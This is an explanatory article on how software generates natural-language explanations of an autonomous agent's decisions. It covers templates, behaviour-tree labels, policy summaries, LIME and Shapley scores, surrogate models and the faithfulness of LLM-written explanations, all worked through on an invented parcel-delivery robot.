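# Generating natural-language explanations of an autonomous agent's decisions with templates, feature importance and counterfactuals

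## The decision, the question and the explanation interface

Explanation generation for autonomous agents is the task of answering, in ordinary language, a person's question about an agent's decision. An agent here is a robot or program that observes its situation and chooses its own actions. For example, a delivery robot turns round in a corridor, and the person waiting for the parcel asks why. To answer, software may fill the gaps in a ready-made sentence, rank the inputs that most influenced the decision, or work out what the robot would have done in other circumstances. It may also pass the robot's records to a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to continue text and can answer questions. The subject belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, but most work in that field concerns machine-learning models rather than agents that act, as Winikoff (2026) notes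 in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*.

### A robot, its policy and its records

An agent's policy is whatever maps its situation to an action. In the usual notation, given in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action, π(a|s). Saulières writes about agents that learn from rewards, but the definition also fits a hand-written rule, a decision tree or a planner.

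The robot in the following example is invented, and simple enough that a reader can check any answer about it by hand. It delivers parcels, and at each decision point it can either go on or return to charge. Its policy takes three inputs: the state of the door ahead, the battery charge as a fraction of full, and the remaining distance in metres.

```
if the door is closed:
    return to charge
margin = battery − 0.005 × distance
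if margin < 0.15:
    return to charge
otherwise:
    go on
```

The rule sets aside half a percent of the battery for each metre and wants a reserve of 15% on top. The order of the checks matters, because a closed door ends the computation before the program reaches the battery at all. Two cases will serve for comparing techniques:

| | Battery | Distance | Door | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
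| Case A | 0.32 | 40 m | open | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 | return |
| Case B | 0.32 | 40 m | closed | not computed | return |

A real robot has many more parts than this. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses "module" for a software component with a particular function, such as navigation, speech or task planning. In the delivery robot, one module would drive the wheels, another would turn camera images into "open" or "closed", and the rule above would be a third. The people who ask questions seldom know how the robot is divided into modules. Love and colleagues point out that people ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, not why pose estimation failed. This is a problem for the explainer, the program that has to answer. If the camera module mistakes an open door for a closed one, the rule still works correctly, so even an accurate explanation of the rule leaves out the fault.

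To answer questions about past decisions, the explainer also needs an event log, a time-stamped record of what the agent observed, decided and did. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for such a log in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. Each robot record must include the time and may also include the battery level, sensor readings, the demanded and actual motor positions, and a decision code with its reason. When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest, so the log may no longer hold the records needed to answer a question about last month.

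The reason behind a decision is the most useful of these fields for an explainer and probably the hardest to supply. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that includes a scale for accident investigators. A robot reaches level 2 by logging its inputs, commands and outputs, level 3 by also logging its high-level decisions, and level 4 by also logging the reasons for them. Logging reasons requires access to the control system's internals, which a robot's programming interface does not normally give. A missing reason would do little harm for the delivery robot, since anyone with the rule and the three inputs can run it again and see which branch it takes, but rerunning a neural network only reproduces the action without showing the reason for it.

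### One decision or the whole policy

"Why did you turn back?" is about one decision, and an answer to it is a local explanation. "How do you decide when to turn back?" calls for a global explanation, which describes the agent's policy in general. A global explanation is broader and, as Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) observe in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, necessarily less detailed. Saulières places a third target between these two, a particular stretch of interaction between the agent and its surroundings.

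The few lines of the delivery robot's rule are a complete global explanation, but the person in the corridor would also need to know the inputs at that moment to understand what the robot did. Similarly, a true account of one return to the charger is little help in predicting tomorrow's deliveries. *IEEE P7001* makes a similar distinction in its levels for end users. A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances meets level 1, and a "why did you just do that?" function meets level 3.

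Learned policies rarely come with rules that a person can read, so global explanations usually offer a substitute for them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) mentions policy graphs, decision trees that approximate the policy, and demonstrations extracted from the agent's behaviour. A small tree of this kind is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the agent. A sentence based on the tree describes the agent accurately only as far as the two agree.

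People standing next to a robot mostly ask the local question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, concentrates on this question because users lose trust when they cannot make sense of behaviour they have observed.

### Fact and foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said they were where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show how a true answer can fail to address the question. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks at all, but he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

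When people ask why P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller counts this as one of the main findings that AI researchers had overlooked. P is the fact and Q is the foil. People ask about what surprises them, and they are surprised because they expected something else, which is the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but it is useless if the foil was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot explains that equally well. A good answer has to identify something that made the difference between the fact and the foil.

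Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no hidden foil, and that a person who asks one out of curiosity wants the uninterrupted causal chain. An accident investigator may well want the same. When the agent has just turned round and left with someone's parcel, it is safer to assume that their question is contrastive.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, write "why A and not B?" as why(A, B). Here A is true, B is false, both concern the same variable or variables, and the two exclude each other. The question about the delivery robot then becomes

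why(action = return, action = go on).

The policy has only two actions, so each decision has only one foil. The asker may have another in mind, such as waiting by the door or leaving the parcel at the front desk, and the robot should then reply that it had no such action to choose. Questions like "Why did you return today when you went on yesterday?" do not fit the form, because they compare two things that both happened and so cannot exclude each other. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats such questions as a separate kind.

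A foil is also easy to confuse with a counterfactual. The foil is only an outcome the asker had in mind, while a counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different outcome.

How much work the foil does is clearest in an example of Winikoff's, a BDI agent (a program built around beliefs, desires and intentions) that wants coffee. It can use a staff card in the kitchen, use the machine in the office of a colleague called Ann, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To "why did you get your own card?" the full answer has six parts:

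- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question adds "instead of a colleague's card", only two parts of the explanation remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The parts about Ann and the shop are removed because they have no bearing on whose card to take. If the asker leaves the foil unstated, Winikoff's algorithm considers every valid foil and keeps any part that is relevant to at least one of them. This avoids omitting a relevant part but makes the answer longer.

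Guessing the foil gives a shorter answer, but it may be the wrong one. In one scenario from Winikoff's study with 104 participants, a pancake-making robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation used tossing the pancake as the foil, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects they had not thought of tossing as an option.

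People are good at guessing foils, and Besch and Gerstenberg have some evidence of how they do it. They showed 200 participants fifteen short scenes. One group chose what the questioner had meant, while other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.58 for what could happen next and 0.62 for closeness), so people seem to work out the foil in hindsight. Four LLMs were given the same task. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in twelve of the fifteen scenes and GPT-5.2 in ten, while two much smaller models managed six and five. Newer models may well do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg suggest a simple remedy in any case, which is to have the asker state the foil.

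### Faithful and plausible

The delivery robot's rule has no input for crowds, so "It turned back because the corridor was crowded" cannot be the right explanation, even though it would satisfy most people who heard it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can have either property without the other. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing account of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend, takes it for the program's actual reasoning, and acts on it.

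Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the system works.

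LLMs have made the distinction more pressing because they can produce fluent reasons with almost no effort. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people exam problems they could not solve themselves, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 61% of the right answers and roughly 53% of the wrong ones. With a text that argued for the answer, they accepted 75% and roughly 58%. Acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, though each group had only 25 people and the study tested exam answers rather than robot decisions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call LLMs' explanations of their own outputs highly plausible and questionably faithful.

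Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should not be treated as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes loses something, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation does not match the process. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs. That question has a definite answer for the delivery robot because its whole process is written out, which is not true of most agents worth explaining.

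### One call for every explainer

Programs that work in very different ways can still share one form of call. In the definition that Love and colleagues give, the robot emits a stream of events V, and an explainer e is a pair

e = ⟨f_e, V_e⟩.

V_e is the part of the event stream that this explainer may observe. The function f_e(q, C) takes the user's question q and a context C, which supplies what the question leaves out, and returns a natural-language text. In their own home-assistance robot, C contains the task, the sequence of skills with the status each one returned, whether the plan was valid, and the time window of the task. For the delivery robot, q might be "Why did you turn back?" and C might contain the parcel delivery as the task, 14:00 to 14:06 as the time window, and a navigation skill with the status "stopped". The definition has no separate argument for a foil, so the foil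 must be included in q or C, or the explainer has to guess it.

The call to an explainer is the same for every implementation, so an engineer can replace a template with a language model without changing anything else in the system. Love and colleagues put templates, feature rankings, a causal model and LLM prompts behind the same call on a single robot. Modules may share an explainer, and a module may also use more than one.

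This interface is convenient, but it returns only text. Suppose a cleaning robot answers, "I slowed down because the floor was wet." One explainer might produce that sentence by looking up which branch of the control program ran. Another might produce it because wetness had the highest score among the inputs, relative to some set of reference values. A third might be an LLM that found a mop in the list of detected objects and wrote text commonly associated with mops. The caller receives the same words each time and cannot tell whether they came from a rule, a statistic or a guess. Love, Andriella and Alenyà warn that when LLMs explain behaviour trees, a common structure for robot control, nothing guarantees that the text corresponds to the tree's reasoning. The caller also cannot see the limits of V_e. An explainer that receives no door events can never mention a door, but its answers will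 read just as well.

Winikoff and colleagues argue that users need to know how reliable a system's explanations are and why. Explanations that come directly from the decision-making module, or from a log of what it did and considered, deserve high confidence. If they come from a separate proxy model, someone has to show that the proxy and the real system agree. Their scoresheet covers reliability once, for the system as a whole. Behind a uniform call, reliability and the reasons for it can change from one question to the next, so each reply would have to include this information, for instance in a second field that names the method and the events it used. The definition of f_e does not include such a field.

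## Templated explanations

The simplest program that fits this interface fills the gaps in a prewritten sentence, called a template, with data from the robot's records and returns the completed sentence. Templates differ mainly in how much work the program does to find the data.

### A message for one condition

Some templates have no gaps. Love and colleagues gave the speech module on the HEXAR home-assistance robot an explainer for a single failure, in which the speech skill times out because the robot tries to say something too long. The explainer tells the user about the timeout. The programmer knew the cause when writing the message, so the program only has to check whether the timeout happened.

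The delivery robot needs one template for each way its rule can end in a return:

```
door closed:
  "I returned because the door was closed."
margin below 0.15:
  "I returned because the remaining {distance} metres would have
   left me with {margin} charge, and I keep 15% in reserve."
```

In Case A, the program fills in 40 metres and 12%. This is a good answer because it gives the actual reason and shows that the robot was only three percentage points short.

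### Sentences from a behaviour tree

Writing a message for every condition is tedious when a robot has hundreds of them. But many robots already run on a structure with readable labels, such as a behaviour tree, and a program can build sentences from the labels. Each leaf of a behaviour tree performs an action or checks a condition, and the inner nodes determine which leaf runs next. A signal called a tick starts at the root and passes down the tree, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running" to its parent.

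A sequence node runs its children from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback node also runs its children from left to right but stops at the first success, so the later children serve as backups. A decorator node has a single child and changes how its result is handled, for instance by running the child again after a failure.

The delivery rule makes a small tree:

```
fallback: deliver parcel
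├── sequence: deliver parcel
│   ├── condition: check door open
│   ├── condition: check charge
│   └── action: go on
└── action: return to charge
```

In Case B the tick reaches "check door open", which fails. The sequence therefore fails before the tick reaches "check charge", and the fallback node moves on to its second child, which sends the robot back to charge.

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, wrote algorithms that answer questions using the labels of the tree's nodes. For "What are you doing?" the answer is the name of the running node. For "Why are you doing this?" the algorithm finds the nearest ancestor with a different name, skipping decorators, and puts the two names into the template "I … in order to …". A robot that collects gearbox parts might answer, "I scan scene for collision avoidance in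 order to insert large gear." Many nodes in real trees exist only for control flow, so Han and colleagues first simplify the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions.

This method would have the delivery robot say, "I return to charge in order to deliver parcel." That is a reasonable statement of purpose, but it doesn't tell the person in the corridor what went wrong. Han and colleagues have a separate algorithm for failures, which looks for a fallback node whose first child failed, searches below it for the failed leaf, and fills in "I could not … because … failed". The delivery robot would then say, "I could not deliver parcel because check door open failed", which is clumsy but identifies the right check.

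The explanations are clumsy because Han and colleagues leave grammar aside and insert the programmer's node labels as written. Their simulated taxi explains that it drops off the passenger "in order to go drop off passenger". The program was supposed to skip ancestors with the same name as the node being explained, but the extra "go" made the names different.

The same labels can also describe a plan. When asked how it achieves its subgoal, the gearbox robot lists three steps: move to where it can see the chuck (the clamp that will hold the gear), detect the chuck, and insert the gear. Roboticists call this narration verbalisation. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) applies it to a mobile robot's routes and adjusts how much the robot tells to the listener's needs. The robot can name rooms or give coordinates, cover the whole route or one part, and summarise or go into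 detail. A verbalised route tells someone who did not see the trip what the robot did, but it does not explain why.

Even the "why" answers from a behaviour tree give little detail. Love and colleagues point out that, of the questions about current behaviour that Han and colleagues' method answers, only "Why are you doing this?" is causal, and the reply names just one ancestor in the tree. Han and colleagues' method also cannot answer "Why didn't you do that?" Love and colleagues instead search a causal model of the tree for counterfactuals.

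### Goals, beliefs and constraints

A BDI agent stores its reasons as goals and beliefs, which are easier to put into templates. A goal can fill "because I wanted to …" and a belief can fill "because I believed that …". If the delivery robot were such an agent, it could say in Case B that it returned because it believed the door was closed. This wording has a small advantage over the plain template because it stays true even if the camera misread an open door. Kaptein and colleagues generated both kinds of explanation from a tree of goals and beliefs. According to Han and colleagues' summary, adults were more inclined than children to prefer the explanations that named a goal.

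Motion planners are programs that compute a path for a robot's arm or body. When one fails, it typically returns only a failure notice. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) designed a message that lists which constraints to drop to make the problem solvable and gives the distance the arm would then end up from its target.

The planner doesn't record that information, so the program has to compute it. It solves the problem again for every subset of the constraints. Among the solutions that still avoid collisions, it picks one that balances low cost, many remaining constraints and a small distance to the target. In one simulated test, the robot could not grasp a water tap. The explanation was that it would succeed if there were no limit on how far it could move between consecutive points of the path and the target were moved by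 0.15 metres.

This can take a lot of computation. Three constraints have eight subsets, but ten have 1,024, and each subset is a separate planning problem. In another test, the planner had ten seconds to find a path, and a user asked why the path had not gone round the other side of a table. The program reran the planner until it found the expected path, which took about 30 seconds, and then explained that the time limit had been too short. The user would have to wait at least that long for the explanation.

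Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 people with experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each, against 4 for the failure reports of the planners they normally used. The comparison is loose because participants rated specific examples of the explanations but their general experience of the failure reports. Three participants also wanted the time-budget explanation to include why the other path took longer to find. One message gives "the basin of attraction of an infeasible local minimum" as the cause, which would not help someone without a background in motion planning.

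### From a table of states to a sentence

Answering "When do you turn back?" requires information about the whole policy, because no single node or log entry contains the answer. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) describe a program that answers such questions using the states in which the robot acted. Programmers mark which functions count as actions and define yes-or-no predicates about the robot's situation, each with an English phrase attached. The program matches the question to a template such as "When do you …?" and collects the states where that action occurred. It then looks for a short logical formula that is true in those states and false in the others, and uses the attached phrases to express it in English.

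Suppose the delivery robot has three predicates, including one for crowding, which its rule ignores:

| State | Door closed | Margin below 0.15 | Corridor crowded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | go on |
| 2 | no | no | yes | go on |
| 3 | no | yes | no | return |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | return |
| 5 | yes | no | no | return |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | return |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | return |
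| 8 | yes | yes | yes | return |

Listing all six return states would make a very long sentence. But states 3 and 4 differ only in crowding, and the robot returned in both, so the program can drop crowding and keep "door open and margin low". Similarly, states 5 and 6 become "door closed and margin sufficient", and states 7 and 8 become "door closed and margin low".

These shorter descriptions can merge again. "Door open and margin low" and "door closed and margin low" differ only in the door, which leaves "margin low". "Door closed and margin sufficient" and "door closed and margin low" differ only in the margin, which leaves "door closed". The result is

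return ⇔ door closed ∨ margin low,

where ∨ means "or". The robot can now say, "I return when the door is closed or when my margin is below 15%." That is the whole rule, and the program found it without reading the code.

The method worked because the table was complete, which a log of real deliveries may not be. If the robot had only been in states 1, 4 and 6, the corridor would have been crowded in both states where it turned back and quiet in the one where it went on. The shortest formula that fits would then be "corridor crowded", and the robot would tell people that it turns back when the corridor is crowded. That explanation is false, although it agrees with every record in the log. A longer log would help, as would running the policy on states the robot has not visited.

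The choice of predicates matters just as much. Without a predicate for the margin, no formula could separate state 1 from state 3, because the robot's situation would look the same in both. Even a correct formula can make a poor sentence if the program translates it too literally. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, a 2019 paper on robots that cite rules to justify their decisions, one answer contains the rule "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". How far participants trusted the robot to follow norms also differed significantly across the study's three types of explanation.

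### The answer in Case B

With the plain template, the delivery robot in Case B says, "I returned because the door was closed." This is true, and it is also faithful, because the closed door ended the computation. But the person who hears it will probably open the door and expect the robot to come back. It won't, because opening the door makes Case B the same as Case A, in which the robot's margin is too low and it returns to charge.

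The decision was overdetermined. It had two sufficient causes, so removing one would not have changed it. The template reports only the door because the rule stopped at that check. A behaviour tree has the same problem, since a sequence node stops at its first failed child without running the later checks.

An engineer can work around this by having the explainer evaluate the conditions that the policy skipped. For Case B, the explainer needs only the logged battery level and distance, and the robot could then say, "I returned because the door was closed, and I didn't have enough charge to go on anyway." Hayes and Shah's method can give a similar answer when someone asks why the robot didn't go on. The method reduces the states in which the robot goes on to "door open and margin sufficient", and Case B meets neither condition.

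The longer answer is more useful, but half of it concerns a calculation that the policy never made. The wording must make clear which half, or the listener will think that the robot checked its battery. Skipped checks are also not always this easy to evaluate. Han and colleagues note that a physical robot may need a while to work out whether a screw is within reach, and the screw may have moved by the time someone asks.

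The template's output also doesn't depend on the foil. Someone who asks "Why did you return instead of waiting by the door?" gets the same sentence about the closed door, and may wrongly conclude that the robot considered waiting and rejected it. A programmer could write a separate template for every pair of fact and foil, but a robot with ten actions would need ninety. Brandão and colleagues avoid this by letting users supply the path they expected, which the program compares with the actual one. However, users had to specify that path point by point, which Brandão and colleagues consider unsuitable for non-experts.

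### Unforeseen causes and changing code

A template can only report causes that its author thought of. If the HEXAR robot falls silent because someone unplugged its loudspeaker, the timeout message does not apply, and the speech explainer cannot explain the silence. At best, it could state that it has no explanation.

The failure algorithm for behaviour trees can produce something worse, a confident denial, because it returns "Nothing went wrong" if it finds no failed node. Han and colleagues describe a common mishap in which sensor noise makes two gearbox parts look alike and the robot picks up the wrong one without detecting the mistake. If every node has returned success, a worker who asks what went wrong will get that answer. Later work that Love and colleagues review adds nodes that monitor important assumptions, so that the robot can warn of a failure before it happens. These nodes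 cover more of the foreseeable causes, but someone still has to specify each cause in advance.

Templates also go out of date. If an engineer lowers the delivery robot's reserve from 15% to 10% but forgets to update the template, the robot will still tell people that it keeps 15% in reserve, and no test of its driving will reveal the error. Reading the threshold from the same variable as the rule would prevent this mistake, but a new check on the parcel's weight would still need a new sentence. The explainer may also run the checks in a different order from the rule. If it tests the margin before the door, it will give the battery as the reason in Case B, even though the rule never checked the battery.

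Explanations built from a behaviour tree need less upkeep because the program reads the same tree that the agent runs. But the node labels are only text, so an engineer can change what a node does without renaming it. Han and colleagues found that their method does not automatically handle custom decorators, so each may need a special case in the algorithm.

### What fixed wording is good for

Despite these faults, templates let an engineer read every sentence a robot might produce before anyone else hears it. Reviewing a few dozen templates takes an afternoon, and a lawyer or a nurse can do it as well as a programmer. The same records always produce the same answer, which makes errors easy to reproduce and fix. Fixed messages and tree labels also take almost no time to look up, unlike explanations that need a new round of planning.

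Checking the wording in advance matters most when a true sentence could cause harm. In *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) worked on texts that tell people what to change to get a different decision, for example on a loan. Advice to lose weight may be acceptable from a medical system but offensive elsewhere. They therefore sorted inputs into four categories, according to whether and how a person can change them, and wrote different templates for each. Users in three domains rated the texts higher on every dimension, including sensitivity and feasibility, though not every difference was significant.

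Salimi and colleagues chose templates partly because language models of the time, such as GPT-3, got numbers wrong, and a wrong number in loan advice can cost someone money. Models have improved a lot since then, so this argument is now weaker, but the numbers in a template still come straight from the records. Some systems have an LLM reword the filled template, as HEXAR does for some of its explanations, but then nobody has checked the final sentence in advance.

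*Templated vs. Generative* (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of templated and LLM-generated explanations. It followed up a system that gave an LLM a robot's behaviour tree, the tree's current state and any violated assumptions, and asked it to explain failures. Love and colleagues report that the user study found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. The result might be different with a current model. The study measured people's perceptions of the explanations, so it is evidence that templates are clear but doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

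A clearly worded template may still contain too little information. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three explanation designs for a robot that avoids obstacles, and participants gave the highest ratings to one that balanced clarity with detail about the situation. They rated it as more complete than one of the alternatives, a difference that was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). The difference in ratings of whether it gave enough detail was not quite significant (p = 0.058). These results are a modest reason to prefer the delivery robot's template with the distance and remaining charge over "I returned because my battery was low."

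## Feature-importance explanations

Templates need something readable to draw on, such as a rule, a tree with labelled nodes or a list of goals. A neural network that steers a robot has none of these, but feature-importance methods need little more than the ability to run the network on any inputs and see which action it outputs. They score each input by how much it contributed to an output. The explainer then builds a sentence such as "I returned mainly because my battery was low" from the inputs with the largest scores.

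Most people who hear that sentence will conclude that a fuller battery would have kept the robot going. The main dispute about feature-importance scores is whether they support this conclusion.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single output of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour nearby. It takes four steps:

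1. Make many altered copies of the situation, for example with a little more charge or a shorter distance.
2. Run the policy on each copy and note the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the real situation.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results and use its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function g(z) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ that minimises

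Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the copies z, f is the policy's output and w is the weight. It usually adds a penalty that keeps the linear model simple.

A real run draws hundreds of copies at random, but four are enough to see what happens in Case A, where the delivery robot has 0.32 of its charge, 40 metres to go and an open door. Let 1 stand for going on and 0 for returning:

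| Battery | Distance | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 20 m | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 60 m | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 20 m | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 60 m | 0.12 | 0 |

If 0.10 of charge counts as much as 20 metres, all four copies are equally close to Case A and get the same weight. In the fitted model, adding 0.10 of charge raises the output by 0.25, and adding 20 metres lowers it by 0.25. These scores are sensible, but they depend on how much the copies differ from Case A. If the battery changes by only 0.01 and the distance by only 2 metres, the robot returns in every copy and both scores are zero.

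Love and colleagues use LIME to explain their home-assistance robot's pizza recommendations. Each explanation gives the one ingredient that mattered most. The recommender is a small decision tree, so a program could also have explained each recommendation by reading off the branch taken.

### Sharing out a difference

Shapley values compare the actual output with the output for a baseline, a set of reference values for the inputs, and divide the difference among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they measure each player's contribution to a joint result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with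 2 seats.

For an agent, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n inputs in a set N, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Put the inputs in some order and switch them one at a time from baseline to actual value. Note how far the output moves when input i switches, then repeat for every possible order and take the average. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

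The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of sharing the difference meets all four of these conditions. The scores must add up to the whole difference. Two inputs that always have the same effect must score the same, and an input that never has an effect must score zero. If the outputs of two models are added together, each input's score for the total must be the sum of its scores for the two models.

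Meeting these guarantees takes a lot of computation, because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact computation. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley scores, therefore estimates them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem for agents that learn from rewards.

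### The delivery robot's scores

Suppose that on an average trip the delivery robot reaches this point with 0.60 of its charge, 20 metres to go and an open door. Its margin would be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. In Case A the margin is 0.12, a difference of −0.38. The battery accounts for 0.32 − 0.60 = −0.28 of this difference, and the extra 20 metres account for −0.10. The order in which the values are switched makes no difference here, since the margin is a simple sum.

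The order in which the inputs are switched does affect their scores for the decision itself. The robot goes on with Case A's battery and the average distance, where the margin is 0.22, and with Case A's distance and the average battery, where it is 0.40. It turns back only when both inputs have Case A's values, so whichever input is switched last gets the full score of −1 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each scores −1/2.

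Suppose that yesterday the robot stood at the same point with 0.35 of its charge and 10 metres to go. With that trip as the baseline, the battery scores −0.03 on the margin and the distance −0.15. This reverses their ranking, although the robot and its decision are unchanged.

Yesterday's trip is an awkward baseline for scoring the decision. With 0.35 of charge and 40 metres to go, the margin is exactly 0.15, so the robot goes on and both inputs again score −1/2. But in standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.35 − 0.20 comes out very slightly below 0.15, so a program that runs the rule will send the robot back and give the distance a score of −1 and the battery 0. Scores on a yes-or-no decision can jump whenever a mixture of baseline and actual values lands near a threshold.

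In Case B, the closed door and the low margin are each enough to send the robot back. In four of the six orders in which the three features can switch, the door switches before at least one of battery and distance, so the robot's return is attributed to the door.

| Case | Baseline | Output scored | Battery | Distance | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | average trip | margin | −0.28 | −0.10 | 0 |
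| A | average trip | decision | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| A | yesterday's trip | margin | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0 |
| B | average trip | decision | −1/6 | −1/6 | −2/3 |

Unlike the template for Case B, the Shapley scores include the battery and the distance, because the method also runs the policy on mixtures in which the door is open. This advantage is small, because readers could not tell from two scores of −1/6 that the low margin would have been enough by itself.

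SHAP normally averages over many recorded examples instead of using a single baseline. An explainer can fill in the missing inputs from any example, or only from examples that match the known inputs. Using any example can produce impossible situations, and Beechey and colleagues prefer matching examples because a network's output in an impossible situation is hard to interpret.

But matching can give a score to an input that the policy never uses. If the corridor is mostly crowded late in the day, when the battery is low, an explanation for a robot with a crowd sensor would attribute part of its return to the crowd, even though its rule ignores crowds. This may be acceptable to an analyst who wants to know which inputs carry information about the decision, but it gives the person waiting for the parcel a false reason.

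### Action, outcome and prediction

With a learning agent, an engineer must also decide which output to score. Beechey and colleagues, extending their 2023 paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish the agent's behaviour (the probability of the chosen action), the outcome of that behaviour (the total reward the agent can expect to collect) and a prediction of the outcome (someone's estimate of that reward).

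In their example, a self-driving car reaches a road sign with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, although the road to the left is just as long. The arrow and the distance each score +0.25 for the action. Both score zero for the outcome, because the car would have done equally well by turning left. Both score −0.25 for the prediction, because the car is further from its goal here than at its next junction, and either part of the sign is enough to show this. The distance has a positive score for the action even though the car steers by the arrows. This is again an effect of matching, because "10 miles" only ever appears beside a right arrow on this route.

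The difference between outcome scores and prediction scores is clearer in noughts and crosses. If both players are perfect, every position leads to a draw, so no square helps to predict the result and all nine have prediction scores of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, those marks have the highest outcome scores, because the agent would lose if it did not see them and block.

Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's estimate of future reward. The resulting scores explain the estimate, so it is a mistake to read them as reasons for what the agent did. Explaining why the delivery robot turned back requires scores for the decision to turn back. Scores for its estimated arrival time would instead explain, for example, why it predicts a late arrival.

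Averaging local scores doesn't produce a global explanation either. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average of an input's behaviour scores over all the situations an agent encounters is always zero. This is because the scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, which cancel out.

### Scores from a surrogate model

All of these methods run the policy on invented inputs, which is not always practical with a commercial robot. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, wanted an explainer for autonomous boats that did not depend on how the control software worked. They collected 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. Each record contained five variables, including the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, along with which of six behaviours the boat was carrying out. They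 then trained several surrogate models to predict the behaviour from the variables.

A decision tree was correct about 90% of the time, as accurate as a neural network. In a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was correct on 99% of 1,331 records. That trial was probably easier, because the boats never had to hold position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others in simulation.

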